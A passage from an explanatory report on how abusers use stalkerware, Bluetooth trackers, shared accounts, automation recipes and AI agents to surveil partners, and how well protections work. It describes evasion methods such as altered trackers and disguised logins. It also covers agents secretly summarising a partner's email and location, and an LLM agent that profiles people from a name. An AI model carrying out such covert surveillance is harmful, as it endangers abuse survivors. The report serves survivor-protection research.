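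Measures that work after the abuser has returned the phone look more promising. Since Android 12, a symbol appears on the screen when an app uses the camera or microphone. The target can see it even though she wasn't there when the abuser installed the app. But the symbol won't reveal an app that only reads texts or tracks location, and she has to be looking at the screen while it is showing.

Jadhav and colleagues suggest a delay before an app receives permission to collect data all the time. If Android asked again the next day, a man who had only ten minutes with the phone might miss the question, but a husband who can pick it up every night would still see it. They also suggest letting users give a particular app an old or less precise location. That might allow a target to limit surveillance without cutting it off, though an abuser who knows where she works could notice that the reported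 location is wrong. Researchers need to test this option with survivors and their advocates before anyone can assume it is safe.

People who expect to be at risk can use Google's Advanced Protection program, which blocks most sideloading. Turning it off requires the user's Google account password and triggers notifications. This is a real obstacle to an abuser who knows only the phone's unlock code, but many abusers also know the account password.

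### Newer versions of Android

Jadhav and colleagues' samples predate Android 14, which placed stricter controls on accessibility services for sideloaded apps. The researchers expected these controls to have a significant impact. Android 15 also sets a minimum Android version that new and updated apps must be designed for, although the rule applies mainly to apps distributed through Google Play.

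The 2025 antivirus test shows that people could still install 17 popular stalkerware apps on Android 15 by following the vendors' instructions. But the testers measured whether security products detected the apps, and did not publish a comparison of what each app could collect on Android 15 and on older versions, so some features may have stopped working.

In at least one case, the operators of UltraMob's Android version used fake web pages to guide people through turning off Play Protect, allowing sideloading and granting accessibility access. Its makers evidently still saw these protections as an obstacle in 2026, and still expected to get past them with the help of whoever was holding the phone. To test the protections properly, researchers would need to install the same stalkerware on several Android versions, give it every permission an abuser could grant, and record what data reached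 the vendor.

| Measure | Evidence | Effect | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's store ban | Google removed 813 of the 1,095 apps that Roundy and colleagues reported | Much of the openly sold stalkerware moved elsewhere | Vendors rename apps or sell them from their own websites |
| Google's advertising ban | Kleidermacher and colleagues describe the 2020 rule but give no figures | Unknown | Vendors still promote partner surveillance on their own websites |
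| Apple's app review | UltraMob stayed on the store for six months | Apple rejects many apps with hidden features, but the number it misses is unknown | Reviewers may not see features that need a code |
| Antivirus detection | AV-Comparatives found detection rates of 53% to 100% in 2025 | The best products have probably improved since 2021 | Scanners miss most dual-use apps and all access through accounts |
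| Warning about or disabling an app | Play Protect detected 9 of 17 apps in 2025 | Disabling stops surveillance by that app, but its effect on the target's safety is unknown | The abuser may see the warning or notice that his data has stopped |
| Android permissions and background limits | Jadhav and colleagues found no capability that had disappeared from newer samples | Vendors gave installers longer instructions | The abuser can approve requests himself, and the effect of Android 14 and later on capability needs testing |

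## Have tracker alerts, account checks and legal action worked better?

Store bans and antivirus scans can't stop a Bluetooth tracker hidden in a bag, because it runs no software on the target's phone. They also can't stop an abuser from reading the target's email on his own laptop. Phone makers now warn people about unknown trackers, and many online services show who is signed in to an account. Regulators have also pursued stalkerware sellers, and a US law lets survivors leave a shared phone plan. Some of these measures find trackers and logins that the target didn't know about, but none of the research on these measures shows that they reduce stalking or violence.

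### How a tag reports its position

A Bluetooth tracker, such as Apple's AirTag, is a small tag that people attach to keys or luggage. In the German survey of support workers, trackers came up more than twice as often as stalkerware. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026) explains that the tag broadcasts a short radio message, strangers' phones pick it up and report their location at the time, and the owner looks up the latest report.

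Location reports from tracker tags are good enough to reconstruct someone's day, but usually too slow to follow her along a street. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) found that AirTags and Samsung's SmartTags could locate half of a person's movements to within 10 metres after an hour. Getting a position accurate to 100 metres usually took at least 10 minutes. Even with an hour's delay, this information could help a man find out whether his ex-wife has seen a lawyer.

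An unwanted-tracking alert warns a phone's owner that an unknown Bluetooth tracker has been moving with them. The phone recognises the tracker by an identifier it broadcasts. According to Delano and colleagues, a tracker typically changes its identifier every 15 to 30 minutes while the tracker's owner is nearby, but perhaps only once a day when they are apart. If an abuser hides a tracker in a woman's bag, her phone can therefore detect the same unfamiliar tracker at home, on the bus and at work, whereas it stops detecting one on another passenger's keys after he gets off the bus.

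The daily change is a compromise. A permanent identifier would let anyone with a Bluetooth scanner follow the tag's rightful owner, but if the identifier changed every minute, the woman's phone would detect what looked like a series of new tags and might not alert her. Delano and colleagues cite a cryptographic scheme that might allow changes every 60 seconds without preventing alerts, but researchers still need to test how well it works when several tags are present.

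### Slow alerts and missed brands

iPhones have been able to warn people about AirTags since iOS 14.5, and about other companies' Bluetooth trackers since iOS 17.5, according to CNET's *How to Tell if Someone Else’s Apple AirTag Is Tracking You*. The early alerts were slow. *AirGuard* (2022) compared them with an Android app of the same name that its researchers had built. Apple's alert took an hour and 45 minutes for an AirTag in a pocket and over four hours for one in a backpack, and it never came for one in a car. The app took about half an hour for the first two and over four hours for the car.

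In *AirCatch*, Mishra, Noubir and colleagues (2026) carried trackers with an iPad and a Google Pixel phone, and alerts still took at least 30 minutes and sometimes more than an hour. An abuser may therefore be able to look up where the target has gone before her phone warns her. AirGuard again warned earlier than Apple's or Google's built-in alerts.

Detection also depended on the tracker's brand. Google's alerts detected AirTags and tags made for Google's network, but missed tags that other companies make for Apple's network. Neither Apple's nor Google's alerts detected Samsung or Tile trackers. AirGuard covered more brands than either, but it doesn't come with the phone, so a target will probably install it only if she already suspects a tracker.

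Mishra and colleagues report that Apple's alerts detected Google-compatible trackers, but they list the iPad's software as version 16.2, which is older than the version that CNET says introduced alerts for other brands. Either the version number or the result may be wrong, so this isn't a reliable test of Apple's current alerts.

In *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues (2025) tested alerts with 50 people who knew about the experiment. The alerts were significantly more reliable and timely on iPhones than on Android phones. Apple has since released a second version of the AirTag, and the trade publication AppleMagazine reports that a firmware update refined its protections against tracking.

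Apple and Google have also written a joint specification for companies that make trackers, so that both iPhones and Android phones can recognise them. The latest version, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026), dates from June 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is trying to turn this work into a common standard, but progress has been slow. In spring 2026, the IETF working group's status page, also titled *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*, showed that its drafts on how tags should behave and how phones should find them had both expired. The group updated its threat model (Delano and colleagues) in August.

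### Trackers that someone has altered

A common standard won't help much against a tracker whose maker or owner has changed it to break the rules. Mishra and colleagues tested altered trackers that kept changing their identifiers, and these either evaded the existing alerts or substantially delayed them. Some also broadcast less often, which made them even harder to detect but gave the owner fewer location reports.

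The researchers built a detector, AirCatch, that uses a tag's radio frequency error instead of its identifier. Every transmitter is slightly off its intended frequency, by a fairly stable amount. If a receiver keeps picking up new identifiers with almost the same error for 40 minutes, they probably come from one tag that is following it. The receiver costs about $10 and connects to a phone.

AirCatch detected the altered trackers on all three test journeys and gave no false alarms on recordings without a tracker, including almost three hours at an airport. However, the researchers checked their alarm threshold against these same recordings. A slightly lower threshold caused a false alarm at the airport, and a slightly higher one missed trackers on the car journey. AirCatch therefore needs a test on new journeys with the threshold fixed in advance. A target would also have to carry another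 device, which an abuser who lives with her might find.

### When the alert appears

An alert helps only if the recipient takes it seriously and knows what to do. Gerhardt and colleagues sent a tracking alert to 19 people who weren't expecting one, and many ignored it. Those who responded effectively and safely already knew something about the technology or this kind of abuse. Confusing screens in Apple's app also made it harder for participants to find a hidden AirTag. The researchers recommend a more urgent warning and a guided process for finding and disabling the tracker.

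Anti-stalking features don't seem to help even people who suspect they are being tracked. In *Stop Following Me!* (Turk and Hutchings, 2024), participants knew that someone might be tracking them and had an incentive to find the tracker, but they rarely used the features, and the features didn't help them.

Disabling a tracker can alert the abuser. An article from USENIX, a computing research association, suggests instead leaving it somewhere other than home, as if forgotten. That might look more innocent, but the abuser could become suspicious if the tracker doesn't move for several days.

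Alerts are least useful to people who live with the partner tracking them. A tag doesn't trigger alerts while it is near its owner's phone, because otherwise people would constantly be warned about their relatives' keys. Suppose a man hides a tag in the car he shares with his girlfriend. While the car is at home, the tag is close to his phone, so she gets no alert. She can get one after she drives away, but if it takes more than half an hour, she may already be at her friend's house.

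Delano and colleagues illustrate other gaps with several composite cases based on reports from the field. In one, an abusive parent plants a tag on a child and turns up at the other parent's new home two days after a family visit. In another, a target is afraid to install a scanning app because the abuser inspects her phone. Delano and colleagues suggest letting people in her position read recent alerts on a different device.

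An abuser who can sign in to the target's account may not need a tracker of his own. He can follow the tag on her keys, and she gets no alert because the system treats him as the tag's owner. Delano and colleagues list 14 threats and judge that only one, the use of several tags at once, has a fully adequate remedy.

### Can people tell who is in their account?

Many online services have pages that list the devices signed in to an account, recent logins, or changes to passwords and recovery details. Some also send an email when someone signs in. Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues studied how survivors use these pages in *Account Security Interfaces* (2023). They searched 220 transcripts from the New York tech clinic and analysed 28 in which 22 survivors and 19 consultants discussed these pages. The accounts were with Google, Facebook, Apple and WhatsApp.

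The pages were often valuable. One client discovered that the recovery phone number for a Google account was their husband's, which might have let him get back in after a password change. Another recognised a login from the abuser's country. A third, who was getting divorced, took a screenshot as evidence every time her husband appeared on the list.

More often, clients and consultants struggled to work out which device was which. One client couldn't tell whether an entry was her own device or her husband's identical one. Another asked whether an old iPhone on the list, which she kept switched off in a box, was still logged in. Using two browsers on one computer could make it look like two computers. Consultants had trouble partly because companies kept redesigning the pages. Facebook alone had five of these pages, which users reached by two routes.

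These transcripts can't show how often people misread the pages, because the researchers chose them for their discussions of account access. The clients had an expert on the phone, so people checking alone probably find the pages harder to interpret.

An abuser can also make the pages misleading. Daffalla and colleagues set up test accounts and acted as an abuser who could already log in. On all four services, they hid a login from at least some of the pages or made it look as if it came from the target's own device. This took some knowledge but no advanced technical skill, because the services relied on information that the abuser's device supplied. The researchers reported the problem to the four companies and met with Facebook, WhatsApp and Apple to discuss possible fixes.

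Many other services also give users incomplete or unreliable records of account access. Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, examined the websites of 100 popular services between May 2024 and July 2025. Twenty-nine gave users no record of account access, and another ten gave no details or only the time. The other 61 described the device or its location, but the researchers managed to disguise a login on all but 20 of them. Some mobile apps may show more than the websites do.

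An unfamiliar entry is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a list with nothing suspicious doesn't prove that an account is safe. More detailed logs would make entries easier to identify, but an abuser who can sign in could also use those logs for surveillance, as with smart-home devices.

Apple's Safety Check, added to iPhones in 2022, combines several of these checks. A user can review which people and apps can see her information and which devices are signed in to her account, or use an emergency option to stop all sharing at once. The emergency option is most useful to someone who has already left, since an abuser would soon notice it. The consultations that Daffalla and colleagues analysed took place before Safety Check came out, so they don't show whether survivors can use it correctly.

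The closest equivalent for many Android users is Google's Security Checkup, which covers devices, recent security events, recovery details and apps with access to the account. One client checked her Google settings and found three apps with access, including an email program she didn't recognise. It might have been the abuser's, or she might have installed it and forgotten.

### Sellers that close and come back

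Legal action can stop a seller from supplying abusers without requiring each target to find the app. The US Federal Trade Commission brought its first stalkerware case in 2019, against Retina-X. The settlement let the company sell monitoring apps again only if it took steps to ensure that customers used them legitimately.

The FTC went further with SpyFone by banning Scott Zuckerman, chief executive of its parent company, Support King, from the surveillance business. It also ordered the company to delete the data it had collected illegally. The FTC alleged in 2021 that Zuckerman and the company had sold apps for monitoring people secretly, and that buyers had to disable security protections on the target's phone, which exposed it to other attackers too. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025), in *FTC upholds ban on stalkerware founder Scott Zuckerman*, reports that the company had also suffered a breach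 that exposed both its customers and the people they spied on.

Less than a year after the ban took effect, a similar business was running under another name. TechCrunch's *Serial spyware founder Scott Zuckerman wants the FTC to unban him* describes leaked data from a spyware app called SpyTrac, whose developers had direct ties to Support King. The leak also contained SpyFone records that the company should have deleted. SpyTrac went offline soon after TechCrunch asked Zuckerman about it, so the leak and the reporter's questions seem to have stopped the app when the ban alone had not.

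In June 2025, Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel its ban on him or exempt his new businesses from the order's reporting and audit requirements, and the FTC refused that December. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner's Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025) describes Support King as defunct and says the FTC cited his failure to comply with the order, including alleged failures to protect personal data in 2023. *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* (2025), from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), welcomed the decision and called the original order one of the strongest ever against a stalkerware company. However, the order applies only to Zuckerman and his company, so his former customers can buy from other sellers.

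A 2023 settlement between New York's attorney general and a group of spyware companies imposed $410,000 in penalties and required the companies' apps to notify people whose devices they monitored. The notification requirement resembles the persistent notice that Google requires of apps in its store, but it also applied to sellers outside the store.

Cutting off income might work against many stalkerware sellers at once if payment companies cooperated. Gibson, Frost and colleagues (2022) examined the code of 6,432 stalkerware apps to see how they made money. Relatively few carried adverts, but 99% of those that did used Google's AdMob service, so in principle Google could have stopped nearly all of the advertising income. Subscriptions and other payments were harder to block because the apps accepted many forms of payment, from in-app billing to cryptocurrency. After Google changed its terms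 of service, sellers moved to other payment processors and some apps stayed in the store. The researchers concluded that one company can reduce the income from stalkerware, but that several would have to act together to remove the incentive to make it.

Some sellers have closed after hackers broke into their systems. *Stalkerware / Spouseware*, an undated online catalogue, lists pcTattletale as hacked and shut down in 2024 and LetMeSpy as breached and shut down. But it lists mSpy as still active, although mSpy also had a large breach in 2024. Even when a breach closes a seller, the target may be worse off if strangers now have her photos and messages. The people behind the company may also stay in the business, as SpyTrac's history shows.

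### Leaving a shared phone plan

A woman who leaves an abusive husband may still be on his phone plan, so he can see her call history or cut off her service. The US Safe Connections Act of 2022 requires mobile companies to separate a survivor's line, and the lines of people in her care, within two business days of a complete request. She must prove she qualifies. USAC's *Safe Connections Act*, from the company that administers US phone subsidies, says she can use a police report, a court order or a signed statement from a professional such as a doctor or social worker.

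The phone company doesn't warn the abuser before it separates a survivor's line. But AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024) says the account holder receives an alert once the line is separate, so a survivor needs a safety plan before she applies. Separating the line also doesn't change who knows her passwords or can see her location through an app.

*Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence* (2023), a set of rules from the telecoms regulator, the FCC, also requires phone companies to leave calls and texts to abuse hotlines off the logs that customers can see. A woman who still lives with her husband benefits without having to request anything or reveal that she is looking for help.

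It is unclear how many people have used the Act to separate their lines. The FCC's *Evaluating The Effectiveness of Emergency Lifeline Support For Survivors Report* (2025) counts applications for a temporary phone subsidy of up to $9.25 a month, which the Act also created, rather than line separations. Of the 5,429 applications between September 2024 and December 2025, almost half came from people who qualified for the ordinary low-income subsidy instead. Of the remaining 2,960, only 17 qualified under the Act, and two enrolled.

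Most of the others hadn't supplied proof that they had asked for a line separation. Some may never have asked, and others may not have kept the paperwork. The subsidy reached almost nobody under the new rules, but the low enrolment doesn't show that line separation itself failed.

The FCC also surveyed phone companies and organisations that work with survivors. It asked whether survivors could separate their phone lines without much difficulty, and of the 77 respondents who answered, 16 said yes, 8 said no and 53 didn't know. Only 3.4% of recipients responded to the survey, so these answers may not be typical, but they suggest that many organisations that could help survivors have no experience of the process. One shelter also said its residents had difficulty getting subsidised phones because they had no safe address to give other than the shelter's.

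Lawmakers have begun to apply the same idea to cars. A 2024 California law requires manufacturers to give survivors a way to end an abuser's remote access to a connected car. This could help someone whose ex-partner follows her through the car's app, but it won't reveal a tracker hidden under the seat.

### Who has to act

These measures place very different demands on the target. An alert requires her to notice it, understand it and respond safely. To separate a phone line, she has to gather documents and apply, and the company must then act by a deadline. A case against a seller requires no action from her, but it can take years and may come long after an abuser has used the app.

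| Measure | Who has to act | What the evidence covers | Evidence of less abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker alerts | The tracker's maker and the phone's maker, then the target | Delays, missed brands and people's reactions | None in these tests |
| Account access pages | The service, then the target | Survivors' use of the pages and successful disguises | None in these studies |
| Bans on sellers | A regulator or court | Orders, breaches of them and one seller's return | None reported |
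| Payment restrictions | Payment and advertising companies | Sellers' switch to other processors | Not measured |
| Line separation | The survivor, then the phone company | Subsidy applications and a small survey | Not measured |

Requirements on companies look most promising when they work before the target has to do anything. For example, if phone companies leave hotline calls off every customer's bill, the abuser sees nothing unusual. Similarly, if ordinary phones could detect more brands of tracker, a woman wouldn't need to know which one her ex-husband had bought.

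Line separation would be a good place to start measuring harm, because the phone company has the date each line was separated. Support organisations could ask consenting survivors about unwanted calls, tracking and threats before and after that date.

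## What changes when an agent can reach someone's location and accounts?

Phone automation apps are the closest thing to AI agents that researchers have studied as a tool of partner abuse. These apps run saved recipes, such as silencing the phone when its owner arrives at work. *Abusability of Automation Apps in Intimate Partner Violence* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined four of them. Apple's Shortcuts comes with the iPhone, and Modes & Routines with many Samsung phones. Tasker runs on Android, and IFTTT on both Android and iPhones.

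The study grew out of the Madison tech clinic's work. On one survivor's phone, an automation recipe kept closing Google Maps and other apps as soon as they opened. The researchers think it was a parental-control recipe that the abuser had repurposed. They also found social media posts about spying with automation apps, including a Chinese post, with more than 32.5 million views, about following a partner's location.

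### What a recipe can do

A recipe's trigger may be a time of day, a change in the phone's state, such as arriving at a place, an incoming message, or a user action such as opening an app. Its actions can include changing settings, collecting photos or locations, and sending messages. Shortcuts and Tasker can also repeat actions in a loop, while Samsung's app runs through its list only once.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the abuser was a UI-bound adversary who had the target's unlocked phone once, for a short time. They then built an example of each of four kinds of abuse, using a different app each time:

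- **Surveillance:** a Shortcuts recipe copied the phone's latest photos to a website.
- **Impersonation:** an IFTTT recipe emailed the target's contacts from her own account.
- **Overloading:** a Tasker recipe kept switching the Wi-Fi on and off, so that the owner couldn't use it.
- **Lockout or control:** a Samsung recipe locked the phone, muted it and put it in airplane mode whenever it lost Wi-Fi, which could frighten or confuse the owner.

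The researchers also compared Shortcuts with FlexiSPY, a commercial spyware product. Recipes fully reproduced 22 of 45 FlexiSPY features and partly reproduced 9. These features vary in importance. The 22 include copying the phone's wallpaper and checking its battery, and six of the nine partial matches concern managing or hiding the spyware. Recipes could not log keystrokes, record phone calls or retrieve the call log, but they could track location and copy text messages, which may be enough for a jealous partner.

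The researchers ran a recipe that secretly uploaded a photo, then scanned the phones with six security products, three for iPhones and three for Android, and none flagged it. The test covered only one recipe, but the result is likely to hold for others, because these products look for malicious apps and the automation apps are legitimate.

### One permission for every task

Phones grant permissions to the automation app as a whole. Suppose a woman allows Shortcuts to use her location so that her shopping list opens when she reaches the supermarket. If her husband later adds an automation that sends him her location, it can use the permission she has already given. Both automations belong to the same trusted app, so the phone can't distinguish the harmful one from the harmless one.

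An iPhone's privacy report can show that Shortcuts used the location, but not which automation recipe used it. The report is off by default, and iPhones and Android phones keep such records for only seven days. Three of the four automation apps have their own history of recipes that ran, but Shortcuts does not.

Some actions, such as recording video with Shortcuts, still require the user's approval each time, but many others run without further approval. When a recipe produces a notice, the notice is small, disappears when the recipe finishes and may not explain what the recipe did. All four apps offer some way to turn notices off.

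Zhang and colleagues propose that phones treat each recipe like a separate app. Each recipe would need its own permission, which the phone would withdraw if the user had not deliberately run the recipe for a while. Because people may approve requests without reading them if there are too many, the phone could ask only about recipes that a detector flags as risky. A notice naming the recipe would stay on the screen until someone responded to it, and the app would keep an uneditable record for at least four weeks. Survivors could export a signed copy of the record as evidence.

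An abuser who often has the phone could approve the request and dismiss the notice himself, as with Android's permission requests. The record would be harder to defeat because he couldn't edit it.

Apple responded to the researchers by pointing out that the attacks require physical access to the phone and recommending a strong passcode. Tasker's developer acknowledged the concern but prioritized usefulness. Zhang told UW-Madison that one company's advice to keep devices away from other people "doesn't reflect reality" in abusive relationships.

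### What is in the public galleries

People share recipes online, so an abuser may not have to build one. To find out how many of these someone could misuse, Zhang and colleagues collected 13,745 Shortcuts recipes from four websites. They reviewed 783 very long ones by hand and screened the other 12,962 automatically.

A filter first discarded recipes that lacked the necessary parts. For surveillance, a recipe needed at least one action that collects data and one that sends data out. A language model then listed the relevant actions in each of the 7,616 remaining recipes and checked whether the collected data reached the action that sent it. The model flagged 1,014 recipes, about 8% of the original 12,962, as usable for at least one kind of abuse. It flagged 656 for lockout or control, 340 for impersonation, 65 for overloading and only 21 for surveillance. Some recipes fell into more than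 one category.

The researchers checked 500 of the model's answers by hand and found 29 false alarms and 25 misses. In that sample, the model appears to have flagged 14 recipes as surveillance, but nine were false alarms, often because the recipe would have alerted the phone's owner. Of the 25 misses, 22 were lockout recipes. The galleries therefore probably contain fewer surveillance recipes and more lockout recipes than the model counted. The researchers also checked 200 recipes that the model had marked "maybe" and found that about 12% could be used for abuse.

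A recipe that someone could misuse was not necessarily made for abuse. The researchers tried 120 search phrases that combined words such as "track" and "wife", and found no recipe openly marketed for use against a partner. They did find 66 recipes with abusive wording, most of which were for flooding another person's phone with messages from the user's phone. None of the 66 could carry out surveillance. But galleries contain only what people choose to publish, and an abuser can build a recipe or get one privately.

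The team has turned the detector into a web service that tech clinics can use to check a survivor's recipes. The service sends each recipe to an outside company's language model, so survivors have to consider whether a recipe contains anything private, such as an address.

### From recipes to agents

Apple's iOS 27 lets users describe a recipe in plain English instead of assembling it step by step, according to MacRumors' *Apple Brings Natural Language Creation to Shortcuts App* (2026). Apple demonstrated this with a recipe that automatically sends someone the user's estimated time of arrival. A user might set this up as a courtesy, but her husband could track her by setting it up without telling her. The Madison researchers had warned in 2025 that AI assistants would make abusive recipes easier to create. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Makes the Shortcuts App Much Less Intimidating* reports that users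 can also ask for changes to a recipe in plain language.

Once created, such a recipe follows the same steps every time, but an agent can decide what to do next based on what it has just read. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes an agent that can draw on connected apps, location and websites where the user is signed in. In Chrome on desktop, it can reach every site the user can. It can search Gmail, draft replies, and check or change a calendar. Tasks can start at a set time or in response to an event, much like a recipe, and up to 15 can run at once. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) adds that the agent keeps working when the laptop is closed or the phone is locked.

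On some Android phones, Gemini can also operate other apps through their screens to do tasks such as booking a ride. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes the feature as limited to certain apps and to recent phones in the United States and Korea. The user chooses whether to allow it always, each time or never. As with automation apps, this setting applies to the whole feature, although Google has promised a separate control for each app.

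### An agent on the target's own device

Suppose a woman uses an agent to sort her email and has also connected it to her calendar. Her husband picks up her unlocked phone and gives the agent a standing instruction. He may not need to grant the agent any new permission, because she has already let it read her email and calendar.

He also doesn't need to know exactly what he is looking for. A recipe could forward every message from a particular sender, whereas an agent could look for any message suggesting that she plans to leave, regardless of sender or wording. It could summarize a month of correspondence in a paragraph. After a few weeks, it might also point out that she usually comes straight home on Tuesdays but has added an appointment this week. It could check each new message as it arrives, even while he is at work or asleep.

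No study has tested these possibilities in partner abuse, so they are inferences from what agents can do in ordinary use. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested agents more generally and found that whoever sets up an agent can make it report on the person using it.

Google designed Spark to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending messages, changing data and submitting web forms. This could stop an agent from impersonating the woman, if she is the one who sees the request. It offers less protection against surveillance, which may require only reading. If her husband can sign in to her account, he can open the agent's summary there, so the agent doesn't have to send him anything.

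An agent on her account may be easier to identify than a recipe. Spark keeps a page for each task that shows the instructions, the steps completed and the files used. A consultant at a tech clinic could probably understand a request in plain English more quickly than a chain of Shortcuts actions. But as with lists of logins, an empty task list wouldn't prove that her husband had never used the agent.

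### An agent on the abuser's side

The abuser can also use his own agent to read what he can already see, without touching her phone. This would build on the kind of access that abusers used most often in the German survey.

Sharing a location every ten minutes produces 144 entries a day and more than 4,000 a month, which are tedious to read through. A recipe can react when someone enters a chosen area, but the abuser has to choose the area first. An agent with the whole record could list the places the victim visits regularly and pick out new ones. Google lists location among the information that Spark can use, which probably means the user's own location. But an agent that can open signed-in websites might be able to read a page showing someone else's location.

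A calendar makes those places easier to interpret. Suppose a wife sees a divorce lawyer on three Thursdays in a row and enters each visit as "dentist" in a shared calendar, but her location shows an office building with no dentist. Her husband might never compare the two. If he asked an agent whether anything in her week looked odd, it could find the mismatch in seconds.

Email gives an agent the most to summarise. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* includes an example request to summarise the user's unread email at seven every morning. If an abuser has connected his ex-wife's account, the same request would give him a daily report on her.

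Home devices record details that reveal little on their own, such as when the front door opened or the heating came on. An agent could combine them with a partner's calendar to estimate when she is alone or whether she had a visitor. IFTTT recipes can already link a phone to household devices, but the person who writes the recipe has to decide beforehand which events matter.

An agent's mistakes could also harm the person being watched. If it mistakes a colleague's address for a lover's, or flags an hour as unexplained when a train was delayed, it could give a suspicious man a false reason to confront his wife. He may find the agent's fluent summary more convincing than the records it is based on, and he may not check them.

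Agents probably weaken one limit on abusers more than any other, which is how much attention they can give to surveillance. An agent might only save work for a man who already goes through every detail himself, but it could make a larger difference to someone who has access and would otherwise soon get bored of checking.

Google says Spark has safeguards against prohibited tasks, but many of these requests would look ordinary. Couples often ask for summaries of a family calendar, for example, and the calendar may look the same to the agent whether the wife shared it willingly or under threat.

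### Who sees the notice?

Phone makers are adding ways for people to see what agents do. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* and Samsung's *How to use AI assistant activity feature in Galaxy devices* (2026) describe several, and Spark has its own task pages.

| Notice or record | What it shows | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Android notification during app automation | That Gemini is working, with a live view of its actions | On the phone running the task |
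| Spark's task pages | Instructions, steps, files and schedules | In the account that gave the task |
| Samsung's assistant activity log | Time-stamped actions from the last 24 hours or 7 days | On the phone |
| Android's planned assistant history | Which assistants were active and which apps they used in the last 24 hours | On the phone |

The Android notification is better than those of most automation apps because the user can't dismiss it while Gemini is operating an app, but she has to be looking at the phone during the task to see it. The planned Android history would list the assistant and the apps it used, so she might learn that Gemini had opened her email but not why. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap with recipes. Samsung's log of individual actions may come closer to showing the task. But a record of one day or one week may be too short for someone who has to wait for a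 clinic appointment, and it is much shorter than the four weeks that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

Google is also working on a general view of the agents on a phone. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported that a test version of Android had a new settings page for agents that can read information or act within apps. Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo* previewed an indicator at the top of the screen that shows when an agent is working. At the end of August, neither the indicator nor the planned history was available. Spark also runs on Google's servers, so a phone's list of recently used apps might not include a task that read her email there.

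All of these notices go to whoever holds the phone or account running the agent. This makes sense when the danger is that an agent will misunderstand its user. But when a man's agent reads his wife's shared location, he gets the progress updates and confirmation requests, and she gets nothing. She could find out only if the service that holds her location or email told her that an agent was reading it.

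### Has anyone documented it?

Researchers have documented people using automation recipes to abuse their partners, but not using AI agents to monitor a partner's location or accounts. Jeong and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that evidence of surveillance by agents outside the laboratory "has yet to surface", although they named intimate partner violence as a risk.

This is weak evidence that it isn't happening. Apple introduced Shortcuts in 2018, and the first systematic study of how abusers could use it appeared seven years later. That study couldn't measure how common such abuse was. Agents with access to so many accounts are much newer, and one that runs on the abuser's side may leave no trace on the survivor's phone for a clinic to find. Clinics could start collecting evidence by asking survivors whether the abuser uses an agent and which shared accounts it could read.

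## How much easier do agents make it to find a person?

An abuser has to search for his target's address only after she has moved out, changed her number and removed him from the accounts that showed him where she was. He may then turn to people search, which means finding and combining information about a named or pseudonymous person from public or purchasable records. He can still do this after she has secured all her devices and accounts.

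### What was already for sale

Home addresses were cheap to buy before chatbots existed. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people. Some run people-search sites, which copy public records, link them to named individuals and sell the results online. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports that a person's details often cost a few dollars or even cents, and that the sites rarely vet buyers seriously. Violent people have used these sites for decades to find, stalk and even murder their victims.

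Many of the records behind people-search sites were already public, but they were much harder to reach. To read a paper record, a man had to know roughly where his ex-wife lived, visit a government office there and perhaps wait for a copy. On a people-search site, he needs only her name, and sometimes her approximate age to distinguish her from others who share it.

Some sites let people opt out by asking to have their listing removed. The public record stays in place, so another company can still copy it. If a woman moves to a new town and opts out of three sites, her ex-husband can't buy her address from those three. But if she later buys a flat, the sale may create a new record that a fourth site picks up. Opting out probably makes her harder to find for a while, but Sherman gives no figures on how often it works or how long the effect lasts.

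### Starting from a name and an employer

Someone using a people-search site has to read the results, rule out the wrong people and look elsewhere for missing details. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that does this work. It searches the web, records what it finds about a person, and uses those facts to guide its next search.

The researchers divide the information into three tiers. Stated information appears directly, such as a phone number on a staff page. Inferred information can be worked out from one source. For example, a blogger might complain about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and remember watching *Twin Peaks* after school. That blogger probably lives in Melbourne and is around 50. Aggregated information can be worked out only by combining sources. If one site names a woman's employer and another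 shows when she goes to the gym, together they may reveal her daily route.

The researchers first tested the agent on 30 people who had agreed to take part, all first authors of papers at a computer science conference. The agent started with each person's full name and main affiliation. Three PhD students did the same task by hand for comparison. In a second test, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked what the agent had found about them.

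| Who searched | People searched for | Facts per person | Correct facts | Time per person | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 researchers | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 30 researchers | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 30 researchers | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| PhD students | 30 researchers | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | None |
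| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 30 volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes | 0% |

The paper's headline result is over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but these figures come from different runs. The cost comes from a Gemini 2.5 Pro run that took 21 minutes. The runs that were both fast and accurate used GPT-4o on the researchers and GPT-4.1 on the volunteers, and the paper doesn't give their cost. Those runs processed less text than the Gemini run, so they probably cost a similar amount or less.

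The agent's main advantage over the students was the number of facts it found. With Gemini, it found about six times as many, but around seven of its 96 facts per person were wrong, while the students made no mistakes. Many of the facts were also harmless, since the largest categories included the researchers' achievements and online profiles.

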